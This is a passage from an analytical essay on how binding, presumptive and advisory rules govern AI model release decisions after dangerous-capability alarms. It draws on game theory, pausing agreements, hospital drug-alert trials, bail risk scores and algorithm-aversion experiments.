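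The limit in this model applies to the decision maker's actions, not the test score. Everyone can see the score, so the rule can refer to it directly. Discretion is useful only for facts that the decision maker knows but cannot prove, so the case for it weakens as evaluators learn to measure more of these facts.

### When the decision maker can break the limit

A limit of 20 customers works only if the chief executive obeys it. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that 92 countries had fiscal rules, such as deficit limits, in 2015, and that governments comply with them only about half the time. The paper's model keeps the biased, well-informed decision maker, here a government, but lets it break any limit. Society can only threaten a penalty, which has a maximum size and hurts society as well as the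 government.

Halac and Yared found that the best penalty scheme imposes nothing on a government that stays within the limit and the harshest available penalty on one that exceeds it, even slightly. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would still harm society and would keep fewer governments within the limit. If the pattern of needs meets a condition somewhat stronger than the one above, the best rule is a single limit backed by this maximum penalty. If the penalty is too weak to enforce the ideal limit, the best limit is looser.

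In the Heron example, the chief executive sometimes wants to keep all sixty customers. A limit of 20 then leaves them 40 short. Penalties are on the same scale as squared errors, so they would accept a penalty of up to 40², or 1,600, to avoid this shortfall. If the harshest available penalty is 900, they will obey only when the limit leaves them at most 30 short, so the company has to raise the limit to 30 to make sure they always obey. This increases the average squared error from 33 to 75.

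The company could instead keep the limit at 20 and accept some breaches. The chief executive would break it whenever the right number of customers was above 25, which happens after one alarm in six. Each breach would cost the company about 1,660, including the penalty, so raising the limit is better. But if needs above 25 arose after fewer than about 3.5 percent of alarms, keeping the limit at 20 and punishing the occasional breach would be better. Halac and Yared prove more generally that, under the best rule, violations occur if and only if penalties are weak and extreme needs are relatively rare, so a breach does not prove that the rule was badly designed. They also show that when stronger penalties become available, society should tighten the limit, and violations will become less common.

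Two of the model's assumptions may not fit an AI company. The first is that the penalty hurts everyone. A fine paid to the government mostly transfers money, and Halac and Yared note that graduated penalties would be best if penalties caused society no loss. The second is that society can commit to imposing the penalty. A board that would have to dismiss a successful chief executive has its own time-inconsistency problem, because dismissal after the breach may only add to the company's losses.

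### Putting a price on overrides

A release decision is often a yes or no, which leaves no room for a numerical limit, but the rule can still attach a penalty to exceptions. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This is a remedy for another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, in which a government that picks the best inflation rate each year ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment. But a strict central banker responds too little when the economy suffers a shock. Lohmann's government therefore keeps the power to overrule the banker, with a penalty for using it. In ordinary times the penalty is high enough to deter the government, so the banker sets policy freely. In an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives way before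 being overruled. The best penalty is above zero but not so high that the government would never accept it.

A presumptive rule works in a similar way. The price of an override is whatever it takes to set the default aside, such as writing a public justification or winning over a sceptical board. Let q be the chance that Heron is dangerous, given everything the chief executive knows after the alarm. With the values used earlier (L = 8 and C = 1), releasing Heron rather than withholding it is worth (1 − q) − 8q, or 1 − 9q, to the company. Suppose the chief executive also gets a private benefit of 0.9 from the launch, and an override costs them k. They will override when

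1 − 9q + 0.9 > k

| Price of an override (k) | The chief executive overrides when the chance of danger is | In effect, the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 21 percent | advisory |
| 0.9 | below 11 percent | presumptive |
| 1.9 or more | never | mandatory |

When the burden of overriding is 0.9, the chief executive overrides exactly when the company gains from it, which is the break-even condition from the previous section. The burden should therefore match the decision maker's bias, but this is hard to arrange because the bias may differ from one launch to the next. If preparing the justification also takes weeks of other people's time, even a justified override loses some of its value.

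People may also make an override more likely by expecting it. If Heron's customers believe the chief executive will give way, they may cancel their existing security contracts before 1 June. Withholding Heron would then do more harm than was assumed when the rule was written, just as houses built on a flood plain in expectation of a dam make it harder to refuse the dam.

### Softened verdicts and tests that nobody runs

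Lohmann's central banker gives way before the government intervenes, and an evaluator can do the same. If Heron's testers expect the chief executive to reject the verdict "threshold crossed", they can avoid a quarrel by reporting "threshold not crossed".

A small model shows how a tougher rule can encourage evaluators to soften their verdicts. Suppose the evaluator works for the chief executive and loses 10, in promotion or budget, whenever an alarm stops a launch. Let x be the probability that the company acts on a reported alarm. An evaluator who honestly reports a crossed threshold then loses 10x on average. One who softens the verdict loses h, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of being caught. The evaluator softens the verdict when 10x is greater than h.

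If h is spread evenly between 0 and 12 across evaluators, the share who report honestly is 1 − 10x/12. The table's last column repeats the calculation for a more independent evaluator, who loses only 5 when a launch stops.

| Chance of action after a reported alarm | Honest reports | Crossed thresholds that lead to action | The same, with a more independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 75 percent | 23 percent | 26 percent |
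| 60 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent | 45 percent |
| 100 percent | 17 percent | 17 percent | 58 percent |

With the dependent evaluator, enforcing the rule every time stops fewer launches than enforcing it 60 percent of the time, because most alarms then go unreported. With the more independent evaluator, full enforcement works best. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company should make sure its evaluator is independent before making a rule mandatory.

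In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Access makes it harder to hide a softened verdict, which raises h, but it doesn't by itself make the evaluator independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, objects that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that size could lose money by stopping a launch.

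A decision maker can also avoid a bad verdict by not running the test. A chief executive who must obey the result may lose the launch, while one who is free to ignore it loses only the time and money spent on testing. At Heron's 60 percent trigger, 170 models in 1,000 set off the alarm. If a chief executive loses 50 when a launch is cancelled, running a test they must obey means an average loss of 8.5, before counting any gain from the warning. They have a reason to skip the test unless they would lose more than that by skipping it. A company can remove this incentive by forbidding the release of any model that lacks a recent passing result. Its leaders may then look for easier tests, so someone else should choose the tests.

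### Two developers, two alarms

How much a company loses by obeying a verdict also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose Heron's company and a rival both receive the verdict "threshold crossed" in the same week. Each can pause or continue. The first number in each cell is the payoff to Heron's company, and the second is the payoff to the rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
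| **Company pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If the rival continues, the company gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. The company does better by continuing in both cases, and so does the rival. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

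A penalty above 1 for continuing reverses the result, making pausing better whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer whose rival pauses gets 2.5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the developer gets −0.5 by continuing and 0 by pausing.

A penalty's effect depends on how much developers expect to pay. A fine of 5 is enough if they think they have a 30 percent chance of paying it, but not if they think the chance is 15 percent. The penalty must also apply to both developers. If only one faces it, that developer pauses and gets 0 while the other continues and gets 4.

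With slightly different payoffs, a smaller penalty can produce two stable outcomes, one where both developers pause and one where both continue. Suppose a developer that continues alone gets 3.5 rather than 4, and the penalty is 0.7. Each developer then does better by pausing if its rival pauses (3 against 2.8) and by continuing if its rival continues (0.3 against 0).

More elaborate models of AI races also have this pattern. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for a prize of 100 over at least five rounds. Unsafe development pays better in every round, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out what happens in a race of this kind if each company is either always safe or always unsafe:

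- If an always-unsafe company has less than a 51.5 percent chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is that both are unsafe.
- Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, each company does best by matching the other.
- Above 92.1 percent, the only stable outcome is that both are safe.

In that game, the danger falls only on the unsafe company. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger rises as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of that research. Both firms race when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research and greater patience about future profits both favour restraint.

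The payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 therefore describe developers whose test verdicts suggest to them only a moderate danger. If the tests convinced both developers that continuing would probably ruin them, both would stop without a penalty. However, Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their own profits, and a danger that two firms can tolerate may be far too great for everyone else.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

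A developer can avoid the payoff of 0 by pledging to pause only if its rival does too. If both sign such a pledge and a court can enforce it, both pause and get 3. If only one signs, both continue and get 1, so a developer loses nothing by signing alone.

The pledge can sometimes hold without a court if the developers face the same choice every month. Each pauses for as long as the other does, and never pauses again once it discovers a breach. Pausing brings 3 a month. Cheating brings 4 a month until the rival finds out, then 1 a month. If developers value each month's payoff at 90 percent of the previous month's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for at least 11 months. If they value it at 80 percent, the threshold is five months. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy it. A pledge that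 covers only public releases would not cover that progress.

Conditional pledges are more likely to fail as the number of developers grows, because one developer's refusal releases all the others from theirs. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59 percent.

The condition may also be too vague to apply. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or explain what counts as close. OpenAI could decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

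Many people in the industry say they want a joint slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday. These statements are evidence that many developers would prefer to pause together, but the temptation to continue remains, because a company that endorses a pause and then carries on alone still gets a payoff of 4, minus any harm to its reputation from breaking its promise.

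### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that links developers' pauses directly to test results. Felstead summarises it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
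4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

Under the scheme, a company loses less by raising an honest alarm. In the two-developer game, a company that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0, while one whose alarm also stops its rival gets 3, so its evaluators are under less pressure to soften the verdict. But the scheme also gives a company that is far behind a reason to raise a false alarm to halt the leaders. Alaga and Schuett's stricter versions make false alarms harder to raise by having an outside party run the tests. Someone must still decide which models are similar enough to pause, and a developer whose own model has passed will want a narrow definition of similarity.

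The scheme has four versions. Felstead considers how each would fare under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they produce.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | Considerable, because courts usually condemn such limits without weighing their benefits |
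| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with a shared auditor | Significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None, if developers are obeying a legal requirement |

Public pressure is the legally safest way to get a voluntary pause, but in the two-developer game it works only if it lowers a company's payoff by more than 1. A contract could set a larger penalty, but a court may refuse to enforce it. A legal requirement can carry a large enough penalty and also covers developers that would never sign a contract. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, makes a similar case for regulation, arguing that it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

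He has also sought an antitrust waiver so that American companies can coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a waiver to start addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. The American Conservative argues that a managed slowdown would create a cartel, and that heavy regulation would shut out newcomers who can't afford to comply.

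The two-developer game can't settle this dispute, because price-fixing has the same structure. Two firms that both keep prices high do better than two that compete, and each is tempted to undercut the other. The table includes only the developers' payoffs, but the public might gain from a safety pause and lose from a cartel. A scheme looks less like a cartel if outsiders run the tests and the conditions for resuming are public, because the companies can't choose when the restraint starts and ends. Those two measures don't help a small company that can't afford the tests.

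Foreign rivals are harder to include. An American waiver or law doesn't bind a Chinese developer, which could continue while American companies pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing as a game between two states and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends partly on how large an advantage the winner would gain and how harmful it would be to lose control of the technology. If both governments thought the advantage was large and the danger small, a pause that bound only American companies would leave those companies with the payoff of 0.

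## Randomised experiments: forced stops, overridable warnings and recommendations

The game theory above assumes that people weigh the downsides of obeying a rule against those of breaking it. Experiments can show what people actually do. When researchers randomly assign people or cases to different rules, the groups should be alike in every other way, so a large difference in behaviour is probably due to the rules. The most relevant experiments took place in hospitals, a Wisconsin court, a university laboratory and online workplaces.

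### An alert with almost no exceptions

Many hospital doctors order drugs through a computer system that warns them about dangerous combinations. A soft alert works like an advisory rule, since the doctor can dismiss it. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes a further step, usually phoning the pharmacy.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the year before. The trial tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop. It concerned the combined use of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

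The researchers randomly divided 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals into two groups. In the alert group, anyone who ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other got a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". They could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Prescribers in the control group saw no message, but pharmacists phoned them about the danger, as they had before the trial.

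The researchers counted a success whenever the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions when a prescriber in the control group would have set off the alert. The alert therefore halved the share of orders that prescribers placed again, from 86.5 to 43 percent. Strom and Schinnar also report that the alert group was 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure is the fall in the odds, which is larger than the fall in the share.

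The effect weakened over time. Successes were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the alert group was still doing better when the trial ended.

Each month the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment had suffered because of the alert, and they found four. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill and needed it to prevent an infection, did not get it at all. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. Before the trial, the same board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it.

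These figures allow a rough comparison of the benefit and harm of removing exceptions. The alert group had 111 successes, compared with the 26 expected at the control group's rate. That is about 85 more, or 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment suffered. If each success were equally valuable, the alert would do more good than harm as long as a delay was less than 21 times as bad as one repeated order. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so the alert protected far fewer than 85 people, and treatment suffered for one patient in 13.

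Nobody knows how many bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar conclude that it isn't clear whether the alert's benefits outweighed its harms, and that finding out would require checking what happened to the patients who received both drugs. The board therefore had to weigh four identifiable patients against an unmeasured benefit. A company that withholds a model has a similar problem, because it can count the sales it lost but not the attacks it prevented.

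Two of the four patients were waiting for the antibiotic, and the message allowed an exception for it. An exception may therefore help little if people don't realise it covers their case or find it too much trouble to claim. The other two patients needed warfarin. The message mentioned no exception for them and told the prescriber to stop the antibiotic first.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of making an alert hard to override, because the control group had no alert. Part of the improvement may have come from getting a warning at the right moment. Few studies compare hard and soft stops directly. Most of them favour the hard stop, but researchers have also seen prescribers avoid the blocked procedure.

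### Alert fatigue

Strom and Schinnar note that prescribers tend to ignore most pop-up alerts. One reason is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unimportant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. Alert fatigue might explain why the effect declined in the Pennsylvania trial, although prescribers there saw the alert only three or four times each on average.

Even so, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all of them found that alerts improved prescribing. A test can be useful even when people reject most of its alarms, as the earlier calculations showed. But obeying an alert can do harm. In one of the studies, a hospital introduced an alert to shorten heart surgery patients' courses of antibiotics, and more patients then developed wound infections.

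Designers can reduce alert fatigue by issuing fewer, better alerts. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts about blood-thinning drugs, with 134 prescribers and 243 patient encounters. The researchers included only alerts that reflected a clear medical consensus, and tested the design with users first. Prescribers changed their order after 34 percent of the alerts, which the researchers considered a high response.

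Adherence was hard to measure in the same trial because, when a prescriber corrected an order in response to an alert, the computer system saved the corrected order and lost the original. The records would have suggested that the prescriber had been right from the start, so the researchers had to change the system to keep both versions. An AI company that keeps only its final release plan would have the same difficulty showing that a test had changed the plan.

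### Slight control over an imperfect forecast

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a formula or computer model after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use such a model if they could change its answers a little.

Participants estimated American high school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the participants knew that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose between using the model and relying entirely on their own judgement. The researchers randomly varied how far people who chose the model could depart from its estimates.

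| Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Laboratory study, 288 participants** | |
| None | 32 percent |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76 percent |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73 percent |
| **Online study, 816 participants** | |
| None | 47 percent |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71 percent |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71 percent |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68 percent |

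The laboratory study also included a group who saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, so they had no choice to make.

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could move them by up to 10. Most people moved the forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3. In both studies, the groups that could adjust the forecasts were more accurate than the group that couldn't, because more people in those groups used the model. Their adjustments often made its forecasts worse.

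In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 online participants a method for their first ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's answers unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Those who had to use the answers unchanged were more accurate than those who could adjust them freely, but less satisfied. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been forced to follow the model, 12 percent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust it. Part of this difference may have arisen because the people forced to follow the model had made no forecasts of their own, and so had not learned how inaccurate their own forecasts would be.

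In that second round, people who adjusted the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used them unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted them freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored them by 24.5. People chose which method to use, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

The savings model discussed earlier favours limited discretion because the decision maker has information that the rule can't take into account. Dietvorst's participants had no information that their model lacked, but limited discretion still helped them because it made them willing to accept the model. This could matter for voluntary AI policies, which a company can decline to adopt or later abandon. It matters less for a law that a company can't opt out of.

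The result may not carry over to a release decision, where there is often no equivalent of a 2-percentile adjustment. Letting five of Heron's sixty trial customers keep access might come close, but releasing Heron to everyone despite the alarm would reject the verdict completely. Dietvorst and colleagues also caution that they did not study professional forecasters, and that tight limits on adjustments may reduce accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks.

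Algorithm aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues fits both findings, since most participants chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but many turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes. An AI company's leaders have probably seen their tests make mistakes, so they may react the same way.

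### A risk score that judges could ignore

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a person under arrest soon has a hearing about whether they can go free until their case ends. The judge can accept a written promise to return, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit, called cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to produce three scores. Two rate the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and the third flags a high risk of violence. A formula then recommends a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation, so this is an advisory rule.

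*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the assessment. Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the scores and in 705 of 948 with them, so the overall rate hardly changed.

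The scores did have some effect on who received which decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations in both groups. Their counts give these rates of agreement:

| The formula recommended | Judge agreed without seeing the recommendation | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
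| Cash bail | 43 percent (149 of 344) | 52 percent (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 85 percent (510 of 599) | 89 percent (543 of 613) |

If a recommendation of cash bail counts as an alarm, the judge followed 52 percent of alarms. But the judge would have demanded cash in 43 percent of those cases without the recommendation, so the alarm changed only about one decision in twelve. An adherence rate for AI companies could overstate the effect of alarms in the same way, because a company that withholds a model after an alarm may already have had doubts about it.

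It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Withholding an AI model creates the same problem, because nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused a disaster.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to solve part of this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime on a signature bond. If fewer people in one group receive a signature bond and then commit a crime, the judge must have identified more of the risky people in that group. In the preliminary counts from Imai and colleagues, people received a signature bond and then committed a crime in 22.4 percent of cases without the scores and 21.3 percent of cases with them. By the same reasoning, needless demands for cash fell by 0.7 percentage points. Differences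 this small could easily be due to chance. Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy, and no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

They also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the formula every time, as under a fully enforced mandatory rule. The formula would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judge did. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad a needless demand is compared with a mistaken release. For violent crime, the judge did better than the formula if a needless demand is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those values, the data don't show which was better. In the Heron calculations, needlessly withholding a model was 0.125 times as bad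 as releasing a dangerous one. At that ratio, the comparison between the judge and the formula would have been inconclusive.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the full thirty months of cases and a two-year follow-up. It found that court officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when officials could see the scores and 58 percent when they couldn't. Across all cases, however, showing officials the scores had no detectable effect on new crimes, violent crime, missed court dates or time in jail. In the group with scores, 28 percent of people committed a new crime, against 27 percent in the group without.

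Two likely explanations, according to Danser and colleagues, are that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so even following every recommendation could have prevented few crimes. Similarly, an AI company might act on every alarm and still prevent little harm if a rival had already released a similar model.

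The trial may also understate the effect of the scores, because in the preliminary data the same judge decided cases with and without them and could have applied lessons from one kind of case to the other.

### Following advice while someone watches

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) found that people can become less likely to follow recommendations when their adherence is visible, so publishing how often leaders follow verdicts could have the same effect. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories. For each of 50 photographs, the worker chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch to it. The workers knew that the system was right 85 percent of the time.

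A personnel specialist would later score the workers, and 30 percent of them would get a second job at double the $10 pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same task.

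Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when their reliance on it was private and 26.2 percent when it was visible. With visible reliance, they rejected more recommendations but were no better at choosing which to reject, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. A worker who always took the AI's answer would have been right about 85 percent of the time.

For half of the workers whose reliance was visible, Almog assured the specialist that everyone had a strong record, and told the workers about this assurance. The assurance made no difference. Other evidence suggests that the workers feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. When Almog asked which strength they wanted their public feedback to mention, the share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also describe their use of AI.

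Their fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers and asked them to score one another. Their pay depended on the accuracy of the partner they were matched with, but they still marked people down for relying on AI. Three extra switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Almog's model of this behaviour starts from a worker who cares only about accuracy. If κ is the chance that the AI is right, that worker should switch whenever they are less than κ sure of their own answer. If observers disapprove of switching, the worker switches only when their confidence is below

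κ − λ

where λ measures the disapproval. With κ at 85 percent and λ at 5 percentage points, a worker who is 82 percent sure keeps their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right. If observers admire switching, λ is negative, and workers give up answers that are better than the AI's. Accuracy falls in both cases.

For AI companies, the effect of publishing adherence figures would depend on the audience. Investors who admire bold leaders might encourage overrides. A public that condemned every override might push leaders to withhold models they had good reason to think were safe. Publishing the reasons for each override, and what happened afterwards, would give both audiences a better basis for judging leaders than the number of overrides.

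### From prescriptions to product launches

A chief executive deciding whether to launch Heron has far more to lose than anyone in these experiments. Almog's freelancers were competing for a $20 job. The doctors in Pennsylvania made thousands of prescribing decisions in six months, and no company's revenue depended on any one of them. We therefore can't assume that the effects would be the same size for AI releases, and even their direction is uncertain. A rare alarm before a major launch should get more attention than a pop-up on a busy ward, but the decision maker also has much more to lose by obeying it.

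The participants also had little power over the rules. A doctor could not reprogram the alert, and the judge in Dane County could not ask the court staff for a lower score. An AI company's chief executive, however, may appoint the people who interpret the tests, order another round of testing or rewrite the policy. None of these experiments measures how often people would use such powers.

A similar trial of AI releases would need too many alarms. To detect a rise in adherence from 60 percent under one rule to 80 percent under another, researchers would need about 80 alarms under each rule by the usual statistical standards. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each makes a few major releases a year. Measuring whether the rule led to better decisions would take even longer, because few of the alarms might involve a model that was actually dangerous.

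Companies could run trials on smaller decisions that are frequent enough to randomise, such as whether to suspend an account that a monitoring system flags. A trial could compare requiring staff to suspend the account with letting them keep it open if they give a reason. The results would help a company design rules for its staff, but they would not show whether its chief executive would give up a launch when a rule required it.

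## Observational studies: presumptive rules in bail and hiring

Most presumptive rules take effect for everyone on the same day, with no randomly chosen control group. To study such a rule, researchers have to search records of past decisions for two groups of cases that differ in little except whether the rule applied. These observational studies can cover far more decisions than an experiment, and they show what people do when their careers are at stake. Several concern Kentucky, where a 2011 law, House Bill 463, made release without money bail the default for most people awaiting trial.

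### How the Kentucky default worked

The law took effect on 8 June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the steps in a bail decision after that date:

1. When someone enters jail after an arrest, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews them.
2. The officer answers a list of yes-or-no questions, mostly about the person's criminal history, such as whether they have missed a court date before. The answers produce a score from 0 to 24.
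3. The officer converts the score to a risk level, which is low for 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.
4. Within 24 hours, the officer phones a judge, describes the case and reports the risk level but not the score.
5. If the level is low or moderate, the default is release without money bail, and a judge who wants to demand money must give a reason. If the level is high, there is no default.

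The score predicts whether the person will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. It was available before House Bill 463, but officers didn't have to tell the judge the risk level. The law required them to report it during the call. It also set a default based on that level.

A judge could override the default by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk, but the court also decides who poses a low risk, so a judge can avoid the duty by disagreeing with the score. That section requires written reasons only when a judge refuses a different kind of release, which defendants earn through a $100 credit towards bail for each day in jail. A companion section does require written reasons for refusing to release defendants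 facing some drug charges. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required courts to put any finding of flight risk or danger in writing, with reasons specific to the defendant.

The rule was therefore only weakly presumptive. In a June commentary for public defenders, Preston (2011) warned that courts which kept their old detention practices would probably be breaking the new laws or distorting them to fit those practices, and advised lawyers to appeal early and often. A Kentucky appeal court would have had little to review if the judge's stated reason was "flight risk", whereas a Minnesota appeal court can check a judge's reasons against a set standard.

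Kentucky's rule also differs from Heron's in that a judge who overrides it is being more cautious than the rule, while a chief executive who overrides Heron's by releasing a model despite an alarm is being less cautious.

### A large change that faded

In 2018, law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform, comparing bail decisions before and after the law. In the first few months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The effect was larger for people at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson said. A study of only the first months would therefore have overstated the longer-term effect.

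A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed. House Bill 463, which was about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People accused of those offences would have been among the easiest to release, so their absence from the later figures probably made the effect of the default look smaller. The decline is similarly hard to interpret because Kentucky stopped using this version of the score in mid-2013.

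Even in the first two years, judges overrode the default in roughly half of the cases it covered. According to Albright's figures, they released 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail before the law, and the law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, to about 46 percent.

One reason is that the default was far more lenient than the judges' own practice. It covered 90 percent of cases, whereas judges had previously released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the state would have had to apply the default to scores below 4 rather than below 14. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in their brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, also found that judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendations.

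### The effect of the default itself

Albright's study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the score stayed the same. It leaves out the offences for which police switched to citations, and it uses high-risk defendants, who had no default, as a comparison group. If something other than the default had made judges more lenient in June 2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. Their rate of release without money bail hardly changed, while the rate for everyone else rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent.

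This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the default both groups would have followed the same trend. Their trends matched before the law, but Albright had less than three months of data from that period.

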